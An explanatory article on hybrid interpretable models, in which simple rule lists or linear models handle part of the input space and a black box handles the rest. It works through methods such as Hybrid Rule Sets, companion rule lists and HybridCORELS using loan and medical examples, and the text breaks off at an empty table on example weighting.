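# When a Simple Model Can Replace a Complex One on Part of the Input Space

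## What it means for a complex model to be overkill on some inputs

The most accurate model for a task is often a black box, meaning a model too complex for anyone to follow, such as a neural network with millions of weights or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees. A simple model is one that a person can read in full, such as a short list of if-then rules, a small decision tree, or a weighted sum of a few features. Organisations that need predictions usually pick one kind and use it for every input. Wang (2019), in *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, argued that they can use both, because a black box can be the best model overall without being the best everywhere. The black box is "overkill", in Wang's word, on the part of the data where a few rules do equally well.

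Wang compares the idea to a hospital, where a nurse or resident can diagnose patients with textbook symptoms, and irregular cases go to an experienced doctor or a panel of doctors. This depends on someone recognising which patients are textbook cases, just as using a simple model depends on recognising which inputs it can handle.

### The parts of a hybrid model

A system that divides the work in this way is a hybrid model. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, write it as a triplet $\langle h_c, h_s, \Omega \rangle$, where $h_c$ is the complex model, $h_s$ the simple model and $\Omega$ the region, meaning the set of inputs that the simple model handles. For an input $x$ the hybrid's output is

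$$h(x) = \begin{cases} h_s(x) & \text{if } x \in \Omega \\ h_c(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The gate is the rule or small model that checks whether $x$ lies in $\Omega$. Deferral means passing an input to the black box. Coverage, $C = P(x \in \Omega)$, is the share of inputs in $\Omega$, so a black box on its own has coverage 0 and a simple model on its own has coverage 1. Wang calls coverage "transparency", as do Ferry and colleagues. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026) instead use the share of inputs outside $\Omega$, which they call "uncoverage".

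*When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) points out that most existing hybrids use the same rules as both the gate and the simple model. An input that matches a rule gets that rule's answer, and an input that matches none goes to the black box. One of Wang's models, for heart disease, has three rules. Two predict disease, including one for patients under 35 whose maximum heart rate is at least 178. The third predicts no disease for patients over 40 whose chest pain is not type 4. Everyone else gets the black box's prediction. Schwartz and colleagues do the same with a decision tree in which each leaf is labeled yes, no, or defer.

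Since at least 1970, statisticians have studied classifiers that may decline to answer. Schwartz and colleagues note that the mathematics is nearly the same as for hybrid interpretable models, but the purpose differs. Work on "learning to defer" aims to reduce mistakes in uncertain cases, and it doesn't require a rule for deferring that people can read. In a hybrid interpretable model, people can also read the gate, which decides which cases go to the black box, so even someone whose case goes there can find out why.

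### When replacement costs nothing

A hybrid's error rate is an average over the two groups of inputs. Write $e_s(\Omega)$ for the simple model's error rate inside the region and $e_c(\bar\Omega)$ for the black box's error rate outside it. Then

$$\text{hybrid error} = C \cdot e_s(\Omega) + (1 - C) \cdot e_c(\bar\Omega).$$

Suppose a bank has 10,000 loan applicants, and 6,000 of them fall in the region where a simple model can replace a complex one. Both models misclassify 4% of the applicants in that region. Outside it, the simple model misclassifies 30% and the complex model 15%.

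| Model | Errors among the 6,000 inside | Errors among the 4,000 outside | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box alone | 240 | 600 | 8.4% |
| Simple model alone | 240 | 1,200 | 14.4% |
| Hybrid, 60% coverage | 240 | 600 | 8.4% |

The bank can read the reasons for 60% of its decisions and makes no more mistakes than before. Subtracting the black box's overall error from the hybrid's shows what this depends on:

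$$\text{hybrid error} - \text{black-box error} = C \cdot \left[ e_s(\Omega) - e_c(\Omega) \right].$$

The hybrid and the black box make the same errors outside the region, so only errors inside it affect the comparison. If the simple model erred on 5% of the applicants inside instead of 4%, the hybrid's error would rise to 9.0%. If it erred on 3%, the hybrid's error would be 7.8%, lower than the black box's. This can happen because a complex model can fit accidents of its training sample, and Ferry and colleagues argue that handing some inputs to a simpler model limits this. Free coverage is the largest coverage a hybrid can reach before its accuracy falls below that of the black box alone.

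In a toy example from Ferry and colleagues, a square is divided into 36 small cells, and a complex model colours each cell black or white independently, which gives $2^{36}$ possible models. If the 16 cells in the middle always form four blocks, each of a single colour, the model doesn't need to colour those cells separately. A simple model that colours only the four blocks has $2^4$ possibilities and can still represent every pattern that occurs there. A hybrid that uses the simple model in the middle and colours the 20 outer cells separately has $2^{24}$ possibilities, so the learner has far fewer wrong models it could choose.

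The region can include hard inputs as well as the easy ones that usually motivate hybrids, because the difference formula contains only the gap between the two models. If repayment among some group of applicants were close to a coin toss, the black box and a one-line rule might each err on 45% of them. Replacing the black box there would not increase the error, although both models would be unreliable.

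### Equal accuracy, equal outputs, equally sound reasons

"The simple model does as well here" can mean at least three things, each stricter than the one before. The weakest is that both models make the same number of mistakes in the region, so their accuracy is equal. A stricter meaning is that both models give the same outputs, so the simple model's fidelity (how often its output matches the black box's, right or wrong) is 100%. The strictest is that the outputs match and the simple model's outputs have equally sound grounds.

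In the loan example, both models are 96% accurate in the region, each misjudging 240 of the 6,000 applicants, but their fidelity depends on how much those errors overlap. Fidelity is 100% if they misjudge the same people, and 92% if they misjudge entirely different people, because they then disagree on 480 applicants. In general, two yes-or-no classifiers that each have an error rate $e$ below one half can disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs to a share $2e$ of them. Fidelity must therefore be high when both models have low error, but on the coin-toss applicants, where each model has a 45% error rate, they could agree on as few as 10% of cases.

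Even when a simple model has perfect fidelity to a black box, one may have better reasons for its outputs than the other. Suppose the simple model approves applicants who have repaid two earlier loans, and the black box approves applicants who applied through a particular branch. If that branch serves all the customers with two repaid loans and no others, the models agree on every applicant until the branch changes its policy. The black box relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. A simple model can also rely on a bad reason. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. A model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history does not explicitly use race, but both features correlate with race in the data. A rule that predicts arrest "because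 they are black" could therefore reproduce many of the model's outputs, but it would misdescribe how the model reached them and give a judge an indefensible reason.

Hybrid models mostly pursue the weakest of these, equal accuracy. Wang's training objective combines errors against the true labels, a penalty for each rule and a reward for coverage, but doesn't include agreement with the black box. Heile, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability*, state that matching the black box's predictions exactly is not their goal. This is sensible, since copying a black box's errors has no merit. But a bank that installs an equally accurate hybrid may still reverse its decision on up to 480 people in the region, correcting 240 errors and introducing 240 new ones.

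### Replacing a black box and explaining it

An older and more common way to make a black box less opaque is to keep using it and explain its outputs afterwards. Post-hoc explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature contributed to a given prediction. Rudin objects to this approach for high-stakes decisions, writing that "explanations must be wrong." An explanation that reproduced the black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation worth having alongside the model must differ from it somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the person reading it cannot tell whether theirs is one of them.

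Schwartz and colleagues point out that LIME, SHAP and several related methods amount to local linear approximations, and that users typically know neither how accurate the approximation is nor which inputs it holds for. Users need a *sufficient* explanation, one that determines the prediction, so that any two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. A rule that makes the decision meets this standard automatically. If the rule is "no disease for patients over 40 whose chest pain is not of type 4" and no earlier rule applies, every such patient gets that answer for that reason. Wang describes a model that decides by such rules as entirely faithful to itself.

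Defenders of post-hoc methods argue that imperfect explanations can still be useful. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that a local explanation can reveal patterns that a global account would miss, provided that its users set careful bounds on it and validate it empirically, much as the sciences manage the biases of human experts. This seems right for someone auditing a model across thousands of cases, because an approximation with a known error rate is useful for that. It is less helpful to a refused applicant who wants to know about their own case.

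Replacing the black box with rules in one region avoids the argument about how to explain it there, but the argument remains for all other inputs. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, suggest using rules where they suffice and an explainer for the inputs the black box still handles. A rule differs from an explanation of the black box because it gives the reason for the hybrid's decision, not how the black box would have handled the same input. It also doesn't show whether that reason is a good one.

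### The dispute over accuracy and interpretability

All of this assumes that the black box is better on some inputs, but Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Rudin argues that for data in tables with meaningful features, careful analysts tend to find little difference between complex methods and simple ones. The best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules about age, sex and prior offences has similar rates of true and false positives on data from Broward County, Florida. This comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems, because Rudin also thinks COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. Stronger evidence is that standard machine-learning methods do about as well as interpretable ones at predicting recidivism.

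Rudin's explanation relies on the Rashomon set, the collection of all models whose accuracy is close to the best achievable. When that set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) attributes the set's size to noise. When outcomes are partly random, many different models perform about equally well, including readable ones. Rudin does not extend this claim to problems such as deciding whether a photograph contains a chair, where the answer is not random. Enormously complex networks dominate on problems of that kind in vision and language. "Simple" here covers more than it once did, including well-optimised decision trees and additive models, which give each feature its own curve and sum the results.

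Others find that black boxes are often more accurate in practice. Wang and Lin say that black boxes more often outperform interpretable models on complicated tasks. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compared models on 13 real datasets by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Black boxes averaged 0.917, an additive model 0.900 and a linear model 0.883. The black-box figure is an average over four kinds of model, so the best of them averaged at least 0.917. Rudin replies that such comparisons hold the dataset fixed, whereas analysts who can read their model find errors in the data and do better on the next round.

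Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, show that requiring a model to be interpretable can lower accuracy, leave it unchanged, or raise it, depending on which of two effects is larger. Restricting a learner to interpretable models can never improve the best model available to it, and may make it worse. With limited data, though, the restriction can also reduce the error that comes from picking the wrong model out of too many candidates.

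Both sides argue mostly from averages over whole datasets, which don't show where a gap lies. In the loan example, the simple model trails by six percentage points overall, and the entire gap comes from the 4,000 applicants outside the region. A critic of Rudin could cite the bank's overall figures, while Rudin could cite the other 6,000 applicants, for whom there is no gap. Ferry and colleagues therefore measure the trade-off by plotting accuracy against coverage and seeing where the curve begins to fall. Rudin's own group has moved in the same direction. Heile and colleagues, with Rudin as a co-author, accept that a gap remains outside noisy domains and respond with small trees that defer part of the data. If the curve never falls, the simple model can replace the complex one entirely, and no hybrid is needed. Otherwise, finding the region where the simple model is good enough requires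 using data to search over candidate rules.

### What replacement is meant to gain

Wang lists three benefits of using rules instead of a black box on part of the input space. People can see exactly how the system made each decision there. The rules use only a few features, which matters when each feature costs money to obtain, as medical tests do. A short rule also takes almost no computing, whereas a black box can be expensive to run and maintain.

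The last two benefits, needing fewer features and less computation, depend on applying the rules before running the black box. Wang's design does this, so the black box never runs on the inputs the rules cover. If a gate instead used the black box's confidence to choose between the models, every input would require all of the black box's features and computation, and only the readability benefit would remain. The bank in the example still has to build and maintain a black box for the other 40% of its applicants.

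A model that uses fewer features can also make predictions earlier, though they may be less accurate. Wang combined rules with a neural network to predict which medical crowdfunding appeals would fail. The neural network used a week of daily activity and was 96% accurate, while the rules used only what was available when the appeal was posted. When the rules covered 82% of cases, accuracy fell to 77%.

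## Finding rules that can stand in for an existing black box

Most methods for building a hybrid start with an existing black box and search for rules to put in front of it. The search needs each training example's features, true label, and black-box prediction. It doesn't depend on how the black box works, so the same method can work with a random forest or a neural network. Wang and Lin point out that a company could therefore supply its model's predictions without revealing the model. The predictions also show which training examples the black box gets wrong, and a well-chosen rule can correct some of those errors.

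Finding these rules is hard because there are so many possible combinations. Ferry and colleagues used 300 candidate rules on two of their datasets, which gives almost 8 billion ordered lists of four rules and about 700 trillion of six. A practical method can check only a small fraction of them.

### Hybrid Rule Sets

Wang's method, called Hybrid Rule Sets, produces a set of positive rules, a set of negative rules and a fallback to the black box. The heart-disease model from the previous section reads in full:

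| | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| If | age is under 35 and maximum heart rate is at least 178, OR serum cholesterol is at least 234, thal is not 3 and the number of vessels is at least 1 | heart disease |
| Otherwise, if | chest pain is not of type 4 and age is over 40 | no heart disease |
| Otherwise | | the black box's prediction |

"Thal" is the result of a thallium heart scan, where 3 means normal, and the number of vessels comes from an X-ray of the heart's major vessels. The model checks the positive rules first, so it predicts disease for a patient who matches both a positive rule and the negative rule, such as a 50-year-old with type 2 chest pain, cholesterol of 250, an abnormal scan and one vessel on the X-ray. Wang's model for restaurant reviews also checks for positives first. It labels a review positive if it finds any of a list of words such as "great" or "delicious",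 and checks for words such as "horrible" only if it finds none, so a review with both "great" and "horrible" comes out positive.

To choose between rule sets, Wang gives each one a score, and lower is better:

$$\Lambda(\mathcal{R}) = \text{error} + \theta_1 \cdot (\text{number of rules}) - \theta_2 \cdot \text{coverage}$$

The error is the whole hybrid's error on the training data, including the black box's mistakes on inputs that no rule covers. The user sets $\theta_1$, the penalty for each rule, and $\theta_2$, the reward for coverage. Suppose a candidate rule would extend coverage by 20 percentage points and raise the error by 0.3 points, and $\theta_1$ is 0.005. If $\theta_2$ is 0.02, adding the rule changes the score by 0.003 + 0.005 − 0.004 = +0.004, so the rule isn't worth adding. If $\theta_2$ is 0.05, the change is 0.003 + 0.005 − 0.010 = −0.002, so the rule is worth adding.

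To generate candidate rules from the data, Wang first turns every feature into yes-or-no conditions, using four cut-off points for each numerical feature. A standard algorithm called FP-growth then finds combinations of conditions that many training examples share. A rule that covers $s$ of the $N$ training examples can reduce the error by at most $s/N$ and improve the coverage term by at most $\theta_2 s/N$. These gains can offset the penalty $\theta_1$ for adding the rule only if $s \geq N\theta_1/(1+\theta_2)$, which sets the minimum number of examples a rule must cover.

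Wang's own thresholds are stricter, at $N\theta_1$ for positive rules and $N\theta_1/(1-\theta_2)$ for negative ones. Wang states that discarding rules below these thresholds never loses the best model, but that doesn't seem right for the score as written. With 1,000 examples, $\theta_1 = 0.01$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$, a positive rule that covers eight examples, all of which the black box gets wrong, improves the score by 0.002 but falls below the threshold of ten. Discarding such rules probably does little harm in practice, since rules with so little support are also the most likely to fit noise.

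The search begins with no rules at all, so the first hybrid is just the black box. Each iteration then changes one rule, choosing among three kinds of move with about equal probability:

- Remove a rule, which makes the model simpler.
- Add a rule, which raises coverage.
- Draw a training example that the current hybrid misclassifies and try to fix it. If a positive rule wrongly caught the example, remove that rule. If a negative rule wrongly caught it, either remove that rule or add a positive rule that covers the example and so takes precedence. If the mistake was the black box's, add a rule that covers the example and gives the correct label.

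When it can choose among several rules, the algorithm sometimes picks the one with the highest precision (the share of covered examples that it labels correctly) and sometimes picks at random. It always accepts a change that improves the score, and it accepts one that worsens the score by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$, the "temperature", falls as the search goes on. For example, a change that worsens the score by 0.001 has a 37% chance of being accepted at a temperature of 0.001 and a 14% chance at 0.0005. Accepting some bad changes early lets the search leave a mediocre rule set that no single change would improve. The algorithm returns the best rule set it found.

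Two further bounds limit the search. If $\lambda$ is the best score so far, the best rule set has at most $(\lambda + \theta_2)/\theta_1$ rules, because the error can't be negative and coverage can't exceed 1. With a best score of 0.10, a penalty of 0.01 per rule and a coverage reward of 0.05, the limit is 15 rules. If the best score falls to 0.06, the limit drops to 11. When the current set exceeds the limit, the next move must remove a rule. By similar reasoning, a best rule set that contains any rules must have coverage of at least $(\theta_1 - \lambda)/\theta_2$, and when coverage is below that, the next move must add a rule. This second bound only matters once the best score is lower than the penalty for a single rule. Wang used penalties between 0.001 and 0.01, so the bound has no effect unless the hybrid makes almost no errors or the reward for coverage is large.

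### Letting the user choose how far to go

With Hybrid Rule Sets, whoever trains the model decides which inputs the rules handle. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) leaves that decision to the user. Its companion rule list is an ordered set of rules, and for any input that a rule covers, the user can take either the rule's answer or the black box's. The rules are meant to become less accurate further down the list, so a user who wants accuracy would accept the first few and leave everything else to the black box. A list of three rules therefore gives four possible hybrids, in which the user accepts none of the rules, the first, the first two or all three.

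In Pan and colleagues' example, a lender can accept one rule that covers 40% of customers and lose 0.2 points of accuracy, accept two rules that cover 70% and lose 0.3 points, or accept the whole list and lose 2.8 points. Nobody knows in advance where a given user will stop, so the training algorithm tries to make every stopping point good. It maximises the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, minus a penalty for length:

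$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} (T_m - T_{m-1}) \cdot \frac{A_{m-1} + A_m}{2} \; - \; \alpha M$$

Here $T_m$ is the coverage of the first $m$ rules, $A_m$ is the accuracy of the hybrid that stops after those rules, and $M$ is the total number of rules. For the lender, the area is 0.58 points below the black box's accuracy, and four-fifths of that loss comes from the last 30% of customers.

Pan and colleagues also used a random search with a falling temperature. Each step adds a rule, removes one, swaps the positions of two, or replaces one with another. Swapping matters because each input goes to the first rule it matches.

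One of their lists predicts delinquency from a survey of young people's exposure to violence. Its first rule, which concerns break-ins by friends and attacks with weapons, covers most of the respondents. The last column below is calculated from the others and shows how much overall accuracy a user loses by accepting every rule up to that point.

| Rule | Share of cases | Rule's accuracy | Black box's accuracy on the same cases | Accuracy lost by stopping here |
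|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | none |
| 2 | 6.6% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 0.2 points |
| 3 | 6.8% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 2.6% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 1.1 points |

A user can see from these figures that the first rule is free and that the fourth is a bad bargain.

An alternative is to train an ordinary rule list alone and attach the black box afterwards. Pan and colleagues tried this with two existing methods. With a random forest as the black box, the companion list had a larger area than either of them on seven of eight datasets. The margin over the better of the two was between 0.4 and 1.1 points, so using the black box's predictions during training helps only a little.

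Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people to choose between a rule and a black box, showing them the estimated accuracy of each. About 80% chose the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate than the black box, and roughly 60% did when it was 5% less accurate. At least 30% still chose the rule when it was 25% less accurate. Pan and colleagues conclude that the end user should choose the model, because preferences vary so much. However, most respondents were computer science and business students answering hypothetical questions, and a loan applicant or a patient with something at stake might choose differently.

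### Linear substitutes

A weighted sum of features can replace the rules. In Wang and Lin's hybrid linear model, an input with a high enough score gets a positive prediction, an input with a low enough score gets a negative one, and the black box handles the scores in between:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w^\top x \geq \theta_+ \\ -1 & \text{if } w^\top x \leq \theta_- \\ f_b(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

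This version is much easier to train because the black box's prediction for each training example is fixed. If the black box predicts "positive" for an example, the hybrid outputs "negative" only when the score is at or below $\theta_-$, so the upper threshold doesn't affect that example. If the black box predicts "negative", only the upper threshold matters. Each example therefore contributes a single standard loss term, and Wang and Lin add a penalty on the gap between the thresholds to encourage coverage. The resulting problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

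The drawback is that training no longer targets the quantities people care about. It uses the loss terms as a proxy for the number of errors and the gap between thresholds as a proxy for coverage, but a narrow gap could still contain most of the data.

Rafique, Wang and Lin (2019) extended the idea in *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, using linear models that each capture the inputs most likely to belong to one class. The published version, *Transparency Promotion with Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors* (2020), covers problems with more than two classes. Training is again a convex optimization problem.

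### Coverage that jumps between runs

Coverage was hard to control in rule-based hybrids, as Ferry and colleagues showed on two standard datasets. One was COMPAS, with 6,150 records of offenders from Broward County, used to predict who will reoffend within two years. The other was Adult, with census data on 48,842 people, used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained Hybrid Rule Sets with 20 different coverage rewards, repeating each run with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). Raising the reward didn't reliably raise coverage, because runs with identical settings ended with quite different rules. On Adult, coverage jumped from 0 to 50% when the reward reached about 0.01.

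Companion rule lists were only somewhat better. Each run offered several levels of coverage, but the levels depended on the seed. A user who wanted at least 50% coverage on COMPAS would have had to accept about 75% in half of the ten runs. On Adult, a user who wanted at least 25% would have had to accept 50% in half of the runs. If a bank used this method, retraining on the same data could change which applicants get a decision with readable reasons.

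Rewarding coverage can cause jumps by itself, so random search can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the only good rule covers half the data, raises error by 0.4 percentage points (0.004) and carries a length penalty of 0.001. Including it improves the objective once half the reward exceeds 0.005. A perfect search would then return 0% coverage for any reward below 0.01 and 50% for any reward above it, and no setting would give 30%.

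Ferry and colleagues' remedy, HybridCORELS-Post, changes both the search and the objective. The user sets a minimum coverage, and the algorithm looks for the rule list with the best combination of error and length among those that reach it. The objective still rewards extra coverage, but Ferry and colleagues set the reward so low that it only breaks ties.

The search is a form of branch and bound, adapted from CORELS, an earlier algorithm for learning optimal rule lists. It arranges all possible lists in a tree, with the empty list at the root, and each branch adds one rule to the end. For any list $r$ with $|r|$ rules, the algorithm calculates a score that no longer list starting with $r$ can beat:

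$$\frac{\text{errors } r \text{ has made} + \text{unavoidable errors among the rest}}{N} + \lambda(|r| + 1)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. The errors $r$ makes are permanent because later rules apply only to the examples that earlier ones leave. Unavoidable errors occur when examples have identical features but different labels, so no model can get all of them right. The formula optimistically assumes that later rules could correct every other mistake the black box makes.

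Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, a penalty of 0.01 per rule, and a best score so far of 0.12. A list of three rules has made 70 errors, and 20 errors among the remaining examples are unavoidable. Any extension has at least four rules, so the lower bound on its score is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. This is worse than 0.12, so the algorithm can drop every extension of that list without evaluating any of them. With 300 candidate rules, this eliminates 297 lists of four rules and about 88,000 lists of five.

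A list whose coverage is below the minimum can't become the current best, but the algorithm keeps extending it because another rule might raise its coverage enough. Once no branches remain to be searched, the current best is certain to be optimal. Wang's and Pan's methods can't provide this guarantee.

The certificate applies only to one training set, one black box, one penalty and one collection of candidate rules. In Ferry and colleagues' experiments, the collection held 230 or 300 rules with one or two conditions each, so the search could not have found a better rule that needed three. The minimum coverage also holds only on the training data. If the algorithm runs out of time or memory (Ferry and colleagues allowed an hour and 8 gigabytes), it returns the best list it has found so far, without a certificate.

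Datasets with many features are the main obstacle. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports that CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of examples but only a small number of features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are 20,000 possible rules with one or two conditions and another 1.3 million with three.

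### A greedy algorithm with a guarantee

*Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) uses a much simpler algorithm than a search for the best rule list, and proves a limit on how poorly it can perform. The user sets a minimum size for rules and a target coverage. In each round, the algorithm considers every rule that covers enough of the remaining examples and picks the one with the lowest ratio of mistakes to examples covered. It then sets aside the examples that rule covers and repeats until it reaches the target. Inputs that none of the chosen rules cover go to the black box.

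This example uses 100 invented loan applicants, a minimum size of 10, and a coverage target of 60%. Each cell shows the number of mistakes out of the number of applicants covered, excluding applicants that an earlier rule already covered.

| Rule | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt above half of income: refuse | 2 of 25 (8%), chosen | | |
| Repaid two earlier loans: approve | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%), chosen |
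| Income above $60,000: approve | 6 of 40 (15%) | 1 of 34 (3%), chosen | |
| Account opened this month: refuse | 0 of 5, too small | too small | too small |

The income rule looks worst among the eligible rules at first, but five of its six mistakes are high earners with heavy debts, whom the debt rule has already refused. After round 2 the list covers 59 applicants, one short of the target, so the algorithm adds the rule about earlier loans. The final list covers 79 applicants and makes 5 mistakes. The rule about new accounts makes no mistakes but covers too few applicants to qualify. Without a minimum size, the algorithm would tend to fill the list with rules like it.

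If there is a list with $k$ rules, coverage $c$ and a mistake rate of $b$ among the examples it covers, the greedy algorithm with suitable settings is guaranteed to find one with at most $4k$ rules, coverage of at least $c/2$ and a mistake rate of at most $4b$. For example, if a list has three rules, covers 60% of the data and is wrong on 2% of the examples it covers, the algorithm's list will have at most 12 rules, cover at least 30% of the data and be wrong on at most 8% of the examples it covers.

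Here is a sketch of the proof. Let $C$ be the examples covered by the better list, which we'll call the reference list. We can rewrite its rules so that they don't overlap. For instance, the third rule becomes "the third condition holds and the first two don't". This splits $C$ into $k$ separate groups. The target coverage is $c/2$, and the minimum rule size is $c/4k$.

1. While the algorithm is still running, it has covered fewer than half as many examples as $C$ contains, so at least half of $C$ is left.
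2. Some of the $k$ groups may have shrunk below the minimum size. Even all $k$ of them together would then hold less than a quarter of $C$. The groups that are still large enough must therefore contain at least a quarter of $C$.
3. The reference list makes $b|C|$ mistakes in total. Even if all of them fall within that remaining quarter, the average mistake rate there is at most $b|C| / (|C|/4) = 4b$.
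4. At least one large group must be no worse than the average. The algorithm picks the rule with the lowest mistake rate among all large ones, so its choice also has a rate of at most $4b$.

This holds in every round, so it holds for the whole list. Each round covers at least $c/4k$ of the data and the algorithm stops once it has covered $c/2$, so it needs at most $2k$ rounds. Frost and colleagues state the limit as $4k$, but their proof gives $2k$ for these settings.

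In general, for any $0 < \alpha < \beta < 1$, the list has at most $k/\alpha$ rules, coverage of at least $(1-\beta)c$ and a mistake rate of at most $b/(\beta-\alpha)$. Changing $\alpha$ and $\beta$ trades these bounds against one another. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, the mistake rate is at most 1.25 times that of the reference list, but the coverage may be only a tenth as large.

In step 4, the algorithm must be able to pick the rewritten, non-overlapping rules, which can combine up to $k$ of the original conditions, so it has to search all such combinations. With 100 conditions, there are almost 4 million ways to choose four, even before allowing for negations. Frost and colleagues allowed at most three conditions per rule in their experiments, so we can only use the theorem to compare their results with very short lists of very simple rules. The theorem also covers only mistakes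 on the training data, and extending it to new inputs requires a further argument about sample size.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee compares the list with other lists, not with the black box. A mistake rate of 8% may be far worse than the black box's on the same inputs. Frost and colleagues don't use the black box's predictions to choose the rules, only to decide afterwards how many to keep. They keep as many as they can while the hybrid's error on held-out data stays within half a percentage point of the black box's.

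This protects overall accuracy, but the algorithm can still pick the wrong region. Wang's objective would reward assigning the coin-toss applicants from the previous section to a rule, since the black box does no better on them. The greedy algorithm would leave them until last, because it counts the rule's mistakes without comparing them with the black box's.

### Rules that hold for everyone they describe

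Frost and colleagues also wanted every reason to be sufficient, meaning that everyone who meets the stated condition gets the same decision. In their example of an insufficient reason, a bank tells an applicant that it refused them a loan because their salary is $15,000, when it gave a loan to someone with a salary of $10,000. Anchors, a popular post-hoc method, can produce reasons like this because its rules for a black box's decisions only need to hold with high probability.

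A hybrid can fail in the same way if its gate is separate from its rules. Suppose the gate is a neural network, and two loan applicants both have debts above half their income. The gate sends one to the rules, which refuse the loan because of the debt, and the other to the black box, which approves it. The stated reason was true of both applicants, but only one was refused. This can't happen if the rules themselves are the gate, because nobody who matches a rule can bypass it.

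Frost and colleagues consider their own method and Wang and Lin's sufficient, but not Hybrid Rule Sets, companion rule lists or HybridCORELS. This is hard to defend for Hybrid Rule Sets and HybridCORELS. Wang and Lin's rule sets have the same structure as Wang's Hybrid Rule Sets, so either both are sufficient or neither is. The answer depends on what counts as the reason for a prediction. "Over 40 and chest pain not of type 4" isn't sufficient for a prediction of no heart disease, because the 50-year-old described earlier meets that condition and gets the opposite prediction. But for their own lists, Frost and colleagues count the failure of all earlier conditions as part of the reason. By that standard, "over 40, chest pain not of type 4, and neither positive rule applies" is sufficient, and so are the reasons that a HybridCORELS list gives. Companion rule lists do lack the property, because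 two people who match the same rule can get different answers if one person's doctor accepts the rule and the other's prefers the black box. An organisation could restore sufficiency by fixing the same stopping point for everyone.

These reasons get longer further down the list, because the reason for the fifth rule's decision includes the failure of the first four conditions. For cases where only unfavourable decisions need a reason, Frost and colleagues suggest using a list in which every rule leads to a refusal. The order of the rules then doesn't matter, and each condition is sufficient by itself. The bank can tell an applicant "your debt is above half of your income" and add any other condition that applies. The applicant then knows what has to change, but changing it may not be enough, because someone who pays off the debt and matches no other rule goes to the black box, which may also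 refuse.

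## Training the simple part first and the complex part on what remains

Most of the methods described so far need a finished black box before they can look for rules. Ferry and colleagues proposed learning the rules first, then training a black box for the remaining inputs. An ordinary black box uses part of its capacity on inputs that the rules will later handle. If the rules come first, training can focus on the rest. The drawback is that the rules can't correct the black box's mistakes, which aren't yet known when the rules are learned.

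### Choosing rules without a black box

Their algorithm, HybridCORELS-Pre, uses the same search, minimum coverage and tie-breaker as HybridCORELS-Post. Since it has no black-box errors to count, it assumes that the future black box will be right wherever being right is possible. It gives a rule list $r$ the score

$$\frac{\text{errors } r \text{ makes} + \text{unavoidable errors among the rest}}{N} + \lambda |r|,$$

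where the unavoidable errors again come from examples with identical features but different labels.

Under this assumption, a rule can at best match the ideal black box, and it always adds a penalty of $\lambda$. Adding a rule therefore never improves the score, and without a minimum coverage the search would return an empty list. The minimum set by the user determines how much of the input space the rules handle. In Ferry and colleagues' experiments, the lists covered barely more than this minimum.

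The term for unavoidable errors looks like a technicality, but it makes a large difference. Ferry and colleagues also tried a variant that minimises the error rate among covered inputs only, which leaves most of the contradictory examples to the black box. They compared the two on ACS Employment, a census dataset of about 203,000 Texans where the task is to predict who has a job. These are the results for one split of the data:

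| What the rules minimise | Coverage | Black box's accuracy on its share | Hybrid's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own errors plus unavoidable errors left over | 80.2% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| Their own error rate only | 80.3% | 60.4% | 71.7% |

The rules' own accuracy works out to about 74% in both cases. The second list gained almost no accuracy by avoiding the contradictory examples, and the black box couldn't predict them well either.

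### Weighting the inputs left over

The obvious next step is to train the black box only on the examples that the rules don't cover. At high coverage, though, few of them remain, and a complex model would overfit. Ferry and colleagues train it on the whole dataset instead and give each example a weight:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{\alpha \cdot \mathbb{1}[x_i \notin \Omega]}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha \cdot \mathbb{1}[x_j \notin \Omega]}}$$

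The indicator $\mathbb{1}[x_i \notin \Omega]$ is 1 for an example outside the rules' region and 0 for one inside it. With $\alpha = 0$, all examples count equally. With $\alpha = 1$, a mistake on an example outside the region counts $e \approx 2.72$ times as much as a mistake on one inside it, and with $\alpha = 2$ it counts 7.39 times as much.

The effect of these factors depends on how many examples are left. Suppose the bank has 10,000 past applicants to train on. This table shows the share of the total weight that falls on the leftover applicants:

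| Coverage | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
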